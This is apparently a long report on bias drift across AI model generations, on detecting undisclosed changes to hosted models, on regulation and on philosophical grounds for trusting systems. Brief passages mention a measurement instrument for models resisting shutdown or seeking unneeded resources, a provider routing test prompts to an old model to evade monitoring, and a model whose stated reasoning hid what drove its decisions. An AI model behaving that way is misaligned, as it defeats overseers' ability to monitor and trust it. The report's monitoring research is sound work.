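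In the newer test, the models rated the content of a tweet rather than its author, so it does not exactly repeat the earlier one. Some of the largest gaps were in ratings of articulation and incoherence, and calling a tweet incoherent is less serious than calling its writer stupid. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants in use in late 2026.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between versions shrank for half of the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

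Feedback training may favour mainstream English. It often relies on reward models, which score an assistant's answers in place of human raters. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that these models generally gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American English.

Current models differ in how they respond to dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities that six models gave to different continuations of a text. All six favoured standard English, even after a passage in African American English. But when the models had to choose between two continuations of such a passage, Gemma-3 picked the matching dialect 63.4 per cent of the time, while Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9 per cent. It is debatable which result is neutral. The researchers treat matching the dialect as the goal, but someone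 who writes in a dialect may prefer an answer in standard English.

### Names on job applications

Name-swap experiments have a clearer baseline, because the same application should have the same chance of success under any name. Still, they have produced opposite results.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert whole documents into vectors. They put names typical of black and white men and women on 554 résumés, and used cosine similarity to find which résumés were closest to each of 571 job descriptions. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and women's names in 11.1 per cent.

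Those percentages count tests with a significant gap, so they do not measure how large the gaps were. The result also depended on how the researchers chose the names. White names are more common in text, and how they allowed for this could determine whether most tests favoured white or black names. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore have been a response to how familiar a name was.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked chat models to decide whether to interview a candidate. With a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, race and gender gaps were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All significant gaps favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

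The company in that test was Meta, whose description mentions diversity, but removing the references to diversity made little difference. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias; Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

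Prompts alone are unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree, because changing the prompt in Karvonen and Marks's tests had a large effect on the size of the gap but not on its direction. The type of model is a better explanation. Wilson and Caliskan's models had learned mainly to predict text and match documents, so they may have kept associations from that text, while chat models also learn from feedback about which answers are acceptable. The measures also differed, since Wilson and Caliskan compared similarity scores and Karvonen and Marks compared decisions about candidates. Neither team ran its test on the other's models, so the effects of model and measure are hard to separate.

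Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by giving 14 chat models the same prompt and the same 24,024 pairs of applications. The table shows results for five of them. A positive gap means the model favoured white candidates.

| Model | Released | Gap in callback rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
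| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates by slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates. Seven clearly favoured black candidates, and two more did so by margins that were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men.

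Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. The OpenAI models in the table fit this explanation, but GLM-5.1, one of the newest models in the study, still favoured black candidates by 1.60 points. The claim of a reversal also depends on a single model from 2023, although the later models are consistent enough to make it believable.

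Llama-3.1-8B had a small average gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. These differences went in both directions, so most of them cancelled out. The neutral result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold in practice, because Gao and colleagues switched off its reasoning and left out the kind of company description that had produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

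Comparing groups only with each other also misses any effect of having a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used résumés without names as its baseline. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Comparing only the three groups could have shown no difference between them.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations than changing its instructions. They compared the model's internal activity for black and white names, found the direction in which the two differed, and moved the activity for every candidate to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for gender. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all tests, including one where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who uses a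 hosted model cannot apply it. It also lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, though two others lost less than half a point.

### Political answers and refusals

Researchers testing for political bias have to choose what counts as neutral, because they can't compare otherwise identical cases, as they can with résumés that differ only in the name. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study, put 200 questions on 12 topics, drawn from real changes in regulation, to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. Measured against the centre of a left–right scale, the answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. The models also hedged more over the same period.

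These two trends may be connected. Suppose researchers score each of a model's answers to 100 questions as −1 for left, 0 for neutral and +1 for right.

| | Left | Neutral | Right | Average, all answers | Average, answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30 | 60 | 10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| New version | 15 | 80 | 5 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

The overall average has moved to the right only because the new version takes a side half as often. When it does take a side, it leans left as much as before. Some of the drift in *Changing Tunes* could have arisen this way if the models started slightly left of centre, as many probably did. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.81, which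 was not significantly different from zero. Zero on such a scale is the midpoint its designers chose, and moderate voters in another country might place it elsewhere.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports changes in how often a model took a position separately from changes in which position it took. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the opening question and to the first message pressing it to answer. When Grok 4.3 took a position, it still adapted its answers to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. The estimate of Grok 3's positions rests on very few answers, and nobody can collect more because xAI no longer offers the model.

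Refusals can also make measurement impossible. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much in response to shifts in Washington. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Their refusals are not evidence of neutrality, since a model that avoids quizzes may still lean one way when asked to draft a speech.

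Comparing how a model responds to opposing political requests can test its neutrality without defining a political centre. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistent models were in tone and helpfulness across pairs of such requests. Scores did not rise steadily across successive models. The average fell from 64.7 per cent for GPT-5 to 43.0 for GPT-5.2, and was 57.2 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models improved a little, from 44.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 51.8 for Opus 4.7, while xAI's fell from 60.1 for Grok 4.2 to 48.4 for Grok 4.3.

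Short-term changes are hard to distinguish from chance. In the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how chatbots scored the same items from day to day. For Gemini and three Claude settings, scores of presidential actions differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days. But the difference had grown by only 0.06 to 0.14 points since the first day, so most of it was probably ordinary variation between answers. Mistral's scores, by contrast, moved by up to 1.0 point, which the researchers attribute to a change in the company's system.

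### Moral values

Some studies of moral values use public opinion as their baseline. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared models' answers to a survey with those of a representative sample of Americans. The survey was based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from the sample and from each other, and the more capable ones differed more. Newer models may therefore be less typical of American opinion, but this doesn't mean their values are worse. A sample from another country would also have given different results.

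Naser (2026), in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, tracked moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan includes it among several drift studies that do not state the smallest change they could detect. *The Moving Target* does allow for chance, but it uses trust-related benchmarks and does not cover moral values. It tested three generations of each of four open-weight model families and found that scores changed between consecutive generations by much more than chance would produce.

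Later models also seem to express a narrower range of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that answers became more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and that training a model to follow instructions both narrowed the range and moved its centre, in a direction that varied between models. A newer model may therefore be more consistent without being more neutral.

The preferences that developers train on can determine that direction. *Value Drifts* (2025) compared training on answers that supported a position with training on answers that opposed it. On abortion, with one common method, training on supportive answers raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.41, and training on opposing answers raised the probability of an opposing answer by 0.68. Another method, using the same preferences, shifted these probabilities by only 0.11 and 0.35.

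## Detecting changes in hosted models from outside

Researchers could compare bias across successive language models because developers had released them under different names. People who use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, also need to know when it changes without being renamed. Providers disclose some of these changes. To detect the others, an outsider has to query the model repeatedly and judge from its answers whether it has changed.

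### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and the models in use. One rater answered them for nine companies, using only public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. The companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

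| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 of 9 |
| A safety test tied to a snapshot that customers can call | 1 of 9 |
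| A way to verify that the model in use is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

A provider can serve different models under the same name. DeepSeek's alias covered ten releases, which customers could follow in the release notes, but a safety test of the first release would be a poor guide to the safety of the tenth.

Even detailed safety reports can be hard to connect to a particular snapshot. OpenAI reported its GPT-5 results under the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the company did not state which snapshot produced the results. Only Anthropic did better, by specifying that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. Abraham and Bucknall consider this only a partial success because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

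No company lets outsiders check that the model answering their requests is the one the company tested. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and it doesn't identify the system prompt or the filters. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, comes closest to a solution. It labels each version with a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes if the contents change, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

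The count for benchmarking depends on a strict reading of the contracts. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking, but five other companies only forbid using their models to develop competing products, which might cover a benchmark. Researchers regularly publish tests of these companies' models, so the clauses are more a legal risk than a practical barrier.

With only one rater, small differences in the ranking mean little. OpenAI has one point more than Cohere, but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage because two of the questions did not apply to it. The zero in the last row is more reliable, since the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. A low score shows only that a company discloses little, and the company may rarely change its models.

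### From a set of prompts to an alarm

To detect undisclosed changes, a tester starts with a fixed set of prompts and sends them with the same settings each time, because varying the prompts or settings could itself change the outputs.

The tester then needs to question the same version twice to measure how much its answers normally vary. Kaplan did this with 40 versions and configurations of two open-weight models. On questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than its task required, two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A 3-point fall on that test would therefore be within normal variation.

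A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten in March and three times out of ten in June. The tester can pool the 20 answers, 12 of which are "yes", and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten. The number of "yes" answers in the two groups differs by six or more in only about 2 per cent of splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

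Finally, the tester sets a threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers often accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, which is reasonable for a single comparison. But running such a test every hour would produce about 438 false alarms a year from a model that never changed (8,760 hours × 0.05). A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more small changes. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that limits the risk of a false alarm however often the tester checks the results. It can detect changed behaviour with hundreds of prompts.

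### How many prompts a test needs

Small falls in accuracy require surprisingly large tests. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 84 to 81 per cent. The tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of prompts:

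n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [v₁ + v₂ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂)] / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. (The old accuracy is also 0.84, by coincidence.) The variances v₁ = 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134 and v₂ = 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154 measure how much individual results vary around each version's average. The drop, d, is 0.03, and ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same prompt.

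If the tester uses different, independent prompts for each version, ρ is zero and the formula gives about 2,500 prompts per version. Detecting a drop half as large would require roughly four times as many.

Reusing the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because some are easy for both versions and others are hard for both. The next table shows the effect of this correlation when accuracy falls from 84 to 81 per cent.

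| Correlation | Right to wrong, per 1,000 prompts | Wrong to right, per 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 130 | about 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 58 | about 1,260 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 15 | about 510 |

The net loss is 30 answers per 1,000 in every row, but it is harder to detect in the first row, where 290 answers changed, than in the last, where only 60 did. Testing both versions on the same prompts therefore works best when there are few negative flips and few corrections. Among 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that reusing prompts cut the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few prompts to reliably detect a gap of the published size.

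Many standard calculators assume separate prompts, and Kotawala also warns that users can easily make a mistake if they try to correct for this by multiplying the result by 1 − ρ. For a fall from 65 to 60 per cent with a correlation of 0.3, this correction gave 515 prompts instead of about 1,028 with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried.

Similar prompts add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the similarity between those questions made the margin of error about three times as large, so the test would need roughly nine times as many questions to be as precise as it had seemed. Repeating each question also improves precision, but in another of Miller's examples it can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes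 from the choice of questions.

A fault that affects few requests is even harder to detect. If it lowers accuracy by 30 points on one request in ten, the average falls by 3 points. Anthropic's own benchmarks missed the 2025 misrouting partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outsider testing the API with 100 questions would have had little chance of detecting it.

Large tests are also expensive to repeat. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Detecting that something has changed can cost far less than measuring how good the answers are.

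### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of a model's answers with a reference sample. The reference can come from the same service at an earlier date, or from a copy of an open-weight model that the tester runs. The method lines up two answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. It then calculates:

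distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If nothing has changed, answers from different samples are about as similar as answers from the same sample, and the distance is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.30 within each sample but 0.22 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. Shuffling the answers between the samples shows whether chance could produce a distance that large.

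With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against several kinds of change. These included watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and its services passed every test. He and his co-authors disclosed the connection and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

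The test may be weaker than these figures suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that its power to detect quantization of smaller models was below 20 per cent, and usually close to 5. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a power of 5 per cent is no better than guessing. Differences in serving software could also produce false results, even with a reputable provider. Gao and colleagues themselves found the test less powerful when it compared characters instead of tokens, and many services return only text.

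### Tracking probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the information that a model produces. Some services return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of its most likely next tokens. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this several times. They calculate each candidate token's average log probability before and after a date, then average the absolute differences across tokens.

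Suppose the probability of one token falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Its log probability then falls from −0.69 to −0.92, which a tester can detect after a few requests if the log probability normally fluctuates by much less than that difference. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 385 answers from each version to detect the same change with 80 per cent power.

To test probability tracking, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. They used AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well each method distinguished altered from unaltered models. Probability tracking scored 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing and 0.88 for a set of 100 algebra questions. Probability tracking could detect ordinary fine-tuning on a single example, but a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less was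 harder for every method to detect.

The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months. They raised an alarm only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Nebius replied that it made changes regularly, but no provider confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

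The main limitation is that only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025 the researchers found that they now had to request at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter.

A later method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. As the study of Richard Feynman's birthplace showed, a model can give different answers to identical requests at temperature 0 when two tokens are almost tied. The method searches for prompts that produce such ties. Even a tiny change to the model can break a tie, and the model then always gives the same first token.

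The tester has to use several of these prompts, because a tie between two tokens can look broken by chance. If the two tokens are still equally likely, three answers to one prompt will all match a quarter of the time. Five such prompts will all look broken only about once in 1,000 tests (0.25⁵), if the answers are independent.

The researchers found suitable prompts for about three quarters of 131 services. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Only one of these changes matched an announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a newer, larger one. This is still better confirmation than the earlier study had.

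### Measuring a change in conduct

Kaplan's calibrated instrument, published in October 2026, measures whether a model has become more or less willing to do particular things, such as seek resources it doesn't need, resist being shut down or comply with harmful requests. A second model classifies the answers. The instrument uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test the first two behaviors.

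Kaplan calibrated the instrument by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on medical advice containing a known share of harmful answers. The instrument could usually detect a shift of 3 to 11 points on the first two traits. The judge model's scoring errors accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision much more than finding a better judge. Very rare behaviour remains difficult to measure. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from 0.9 per cent would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

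| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Under $1 per audit, or about $146 a year for hourly checks | Median power of 77%, but an AUC of 0.67 for small changes |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.92 for the same small changes |
| Prompts with near-ties | Text at temperature 0 | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.90 in a similar test |
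| Kaplan's instrument | Text and a second model as judge | A few hundred scored answers per version and trait | Shifts of 3 to 11 points in a named trait |

The yearly costs are estimates at GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking is the best cheap early warning if the service allows it, and near-tied prompts are the best substitute if not. Only Kaplan's method shows the direction in which the model's behavior has changed, but nobody has yet tested it on a hosted model that a provider updated.

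The results of outside testing depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned one model on advice that was 75 per cent harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it scored only 1.2 points lower on declining unnecessary resources than a version trained on correct advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. A tester who used only the default setting would have missed almost all of the change.

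### Why a detected change may be harmless

A sensitive test flags any lasting difference, including improvements. Such a test should have flagged the October 2025 update that made GPT-5 respond more safely to distressed users. In one case from Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text.

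Gao and colleagues compared the distance between the two services in each pair with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. Distance accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the difference in accuracy. In some pairs, the two services gave very different answers but were about equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether resellers, which pass requests on to other providers' models, are using the model they claim. The auditor prompts the model 250 times in all to choose a letter, number or colour, then compares how often each choice comes up with how often it does on the official service. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and usually detected a substituted model. But a hidden change to the system prompt or other settings could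 also trigger an alarm, even if the reseller was using the right model.

Tests can also miss changes. A test that examines only the first token could miss a change that makes long answers shorter. A provider could recognise a test that sends the letter "x" every hour and route those requests to the old model. Testing the API also would not detect changes to a separate product, such as a change to the system prompt in Claude Code.

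An alarm is useful because it prompts users to look more closely at the tasks that matter to them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that companies write down what their software needs from a model, test each kind of risk separately, and adopt an update only if it passes. A company might require 95 per cent of database code to pass its tests and every JSON file to have a valid format. Separate tests prevent a gain in one area from hiding a failure in another. The method works best with fixed snapshots, because a company can't postpone an update that the provider makes under an alias.

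The researchers' own trial shows why such tests need a baseline. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, and the next day's version failed one. The researchers took this as a sign of an undisclosed change, but they ran each prompt three to five times, so the failure could easily have been ordinary variation. They acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition.

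### When the true outcomes arrive late

Testers can detect changes in a hosted language model by repeating fixed prompts, because they control the input. Repeating inputs would not show that an unchanged risk-scoring model has lost accuracy as the world changed, because the same records would still get the same scores. The organisation using the model has to compare its predictions with real outcomes, which may take months or years to appear.

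A hypothetical bank makes 1,000 loans a month and uses a model to predict which customers will default within a year. It expects 50 defaults from each month's loans, but an economic downturn raises the number to 70. A single month's loans are enough to detect that difference, but the bank must wait a year for the full count, and by then it has used the model for about 12,000 loans.

The applications themselves arrive at once, so the bank can check whether they have changed. A common measure is the population stability index. For each category of applicant, the bank takes the new share minus the old share, multiplies it by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the results. If the proportion of self-employed applicants rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the index is:

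(0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40/0.20) + (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60/0.80) ≈ 0.20

By a common rule of thumb, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants investigation. It signals a change in the inputs before anyone can measure a loss of accuracy, and accuracy may never fall. If the model already predicts the risk of self-employed applicants correctly, its predictions remain sound. This is covariate shift without concept drift, in the statistical terms used for the sepsis models.

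The downturn could also raise everyone's risk of default without changing the applications. The index would then stay at zero while the model underestimated defaults. Monitoring inputs therefore helps decide where to look, but it cannot replace checking predictions against outcomes.

The bank can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier event, such as a missed payment in the first three months. That event is only a stand-in for default, so the bank has to check that it still predicts default. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so even complete repayment records leave out some of the people the model scored.

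### Legal duties after release

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and report serious problems.

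A change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Systems that keep learning after release can change without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

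These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "substantial modification" rarely come with a measurable threshold. The European Commission has published one for general-purpose models, based on how much computing is used to modify them. It mainly concerns fine-tuning, so it would not cover a new system prompt or filter, even one that greatly changed the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, measurable drift would require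 updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the router would require disclosure. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a provider could learn to pass the chosen tests while its model changed in other ways.

The definition is especially hard to apply to a product built on someone else's model. If a company sells hiring software that calls a language model through an alias, an undisclosed update could affect the software's compliance without the company knowing. The company would reduce that risk by using a fixed snapshot and repeating its own tests.

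The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

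For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to detect at least as many strokes as the old one on a separate set of scans, with no more false alarms. If the new version failed this test, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker would normally have to submit a new application before the software could be used for a different disease.

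Such a plan works well for updates the manufacturer intends to make. It does not protect a device from changes in patients or hospital routines, which the manufacturer and the hospital still have to monitor for.

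## Whether past performance justifies relying on a system

Monitoring often reveals a problem only after the system has been in use for weeks or months. In the meantime, a hospital or company has to decide whether to act on the system's output, and its main reason for doing so is usually that the system has done well before. That argument has four premises:

- The system in use is the one that did well in the test.
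- The conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test.
- The test measured what matters.
- If the system became harmful, someone would notice in time.

### How well each premise holds

A familiar name is poor evidence that a system hasn't changed. GPT-4's answers changed greatly between March and June 2023, and Claude got worse in 2025 and 2026 for reasons outside its weights. Customers can reduce the risk of such changes by choosing a dated snapshot, and one snapshot of GPT-4o showed no trend over three months of testing. They still have to trust the provider, because none of the nine companies in the Silent Updates Scorecard lets outsiders verify which model is answering. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines avoids this problem.

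A system that has not changed can still face new conditions. Sepsis alerts surged in spring 2020, and language models that handle a complete request well do worse when the details arrive over several messages. But much of the measured decline in performance is mild. A model trained on Hong Kong intensive-care patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 almost as well as one trained on patients from 2017. So it is often safe to assume that next month will resemble this one, but the assumption can fail suddenly when a new disease or a new set of diagnosis codes arrives.

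A test can also measure the wrong thing from the start. The health-care algorithm predicted costs accurately, but hospitals used it to judge need. A longer record of accurate cost predictions would have made it look more trustworthy without showing that it judged need well. A test of cost predictions can be enough for a narrow purpose, such as setting an insurer's budget. But someone still has to check that the test fits the purpose, even after years of use.

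Some harms are easier to notice than others. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and nurses at Michigan reported the excess sepsis alerts themselves. But Anthropic took weeks to find the 2025 faults, and detecting a three-point fall in accuracy can take thousands of prompts. Watching for changes won't reveal a bias that was present from the first day.

Noticing harm can partly make up for not knowing whether anything has changed. Suppose each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. Without monitoring, the system, the conditions and the test all have to be right:

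0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

With monitoring, an organisation is also safe if something has changed but someone would notice:

0.9 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

Here 0.19 is the chance that the system or the conditions have changed, and 0.1 is the chance that nobody would notice the change. Even perfect monitoring for changes could not raise the result above 0.9, because it would not show whether the original test measured the right thing.

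### Trusting a process without understanding it

Process reliabilism, a philosophical theory developed by Alvin Goldman, supports relying on a good record. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's espresso example, another good cup tomorrow is more likely if today's came from a reliable machine that remains available than if it came by luck from an unreliable one.

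Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. On their account, called computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for that:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match measurements of the real world.
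- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, though one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population infected.
- A history of successes and failures shows which methods have worked before.
- Experts judge the assumptions and whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

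Goldman's theory doesn't require people to justify their trust in the process. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for trusting each check, although they concede they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Durán's *Beyond transparency* later extended the account to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying trust by explaining an algorithm's inner workings.

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan doubt that computational reliabilism transfers easily to machine learning. Experts and past use are good evidence of a model's reliability only in a field with settled standards for using models, and machine learning often disrupts those standards. For example, people disagree about how far judges should rely on risk scores. Grote and colleagues therefore suggest that computational reliabilism may already require the understanding of a model's reliability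 that it is supposed to provide.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the Epic sepsis model, which looked like a history of success and a sign of expert approval, but at the University of Michigan it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Widespread use is evidence of reliability only if someone has recorded how often the output was right.

Relying on a system may also require a moral justification that a good record doesn't provide. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so. It distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns whether a belief is well founded, from moral justification. A court could know that a risk score is right 80 per cent of the time and still owe the defendant a reason for its decision.

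### What a test result guarantees

Statistical theory gives a more exact guarantee than a general record of success. Suppose a developer tests a finished model on 1,000 cases drawn at random from those it will be used on. If its true accuracy is 90 per cent, the measured accuracy will be within about 1.9 points of that figure 95 per cent of the time.

One of the two conditions Grote and colleagues give for guaranteeing a system's accuracy from its test results is that the developer must not have used the test cases to choose the model. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90 per cent and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 92.4 per cent on 1,000 cases by luck alone. A developer who picks that model and reports its score overstates its accuracy by more than two percentage points.

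The test cases must also come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Otherwise the theory guarantees nothing, and developers have to find out by experiment which changes a model can tolerate. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of one thing, such as a model's accuracy, under specific changes to another, such as the mix of patients. Grote and colleagues add that the context determines which changes are reasonable to expect, and that how much loss of accuracy a user can accept depends on how serious the errors would be.

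Calling a model "robust" is incomplete without saying which changes it can withstand. A vendor could state, for example, that a sepsis model's AUC stays above 0.80 when the share of patients over 65 rises from 40 to 60 per cent. A hospital could check that claim and would know that it did not cover a new disease. But someone has to think of the changes in advance, and few developers in 2015 would have listed a coronavirus pandemic.

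### Equal scores and different behaviour

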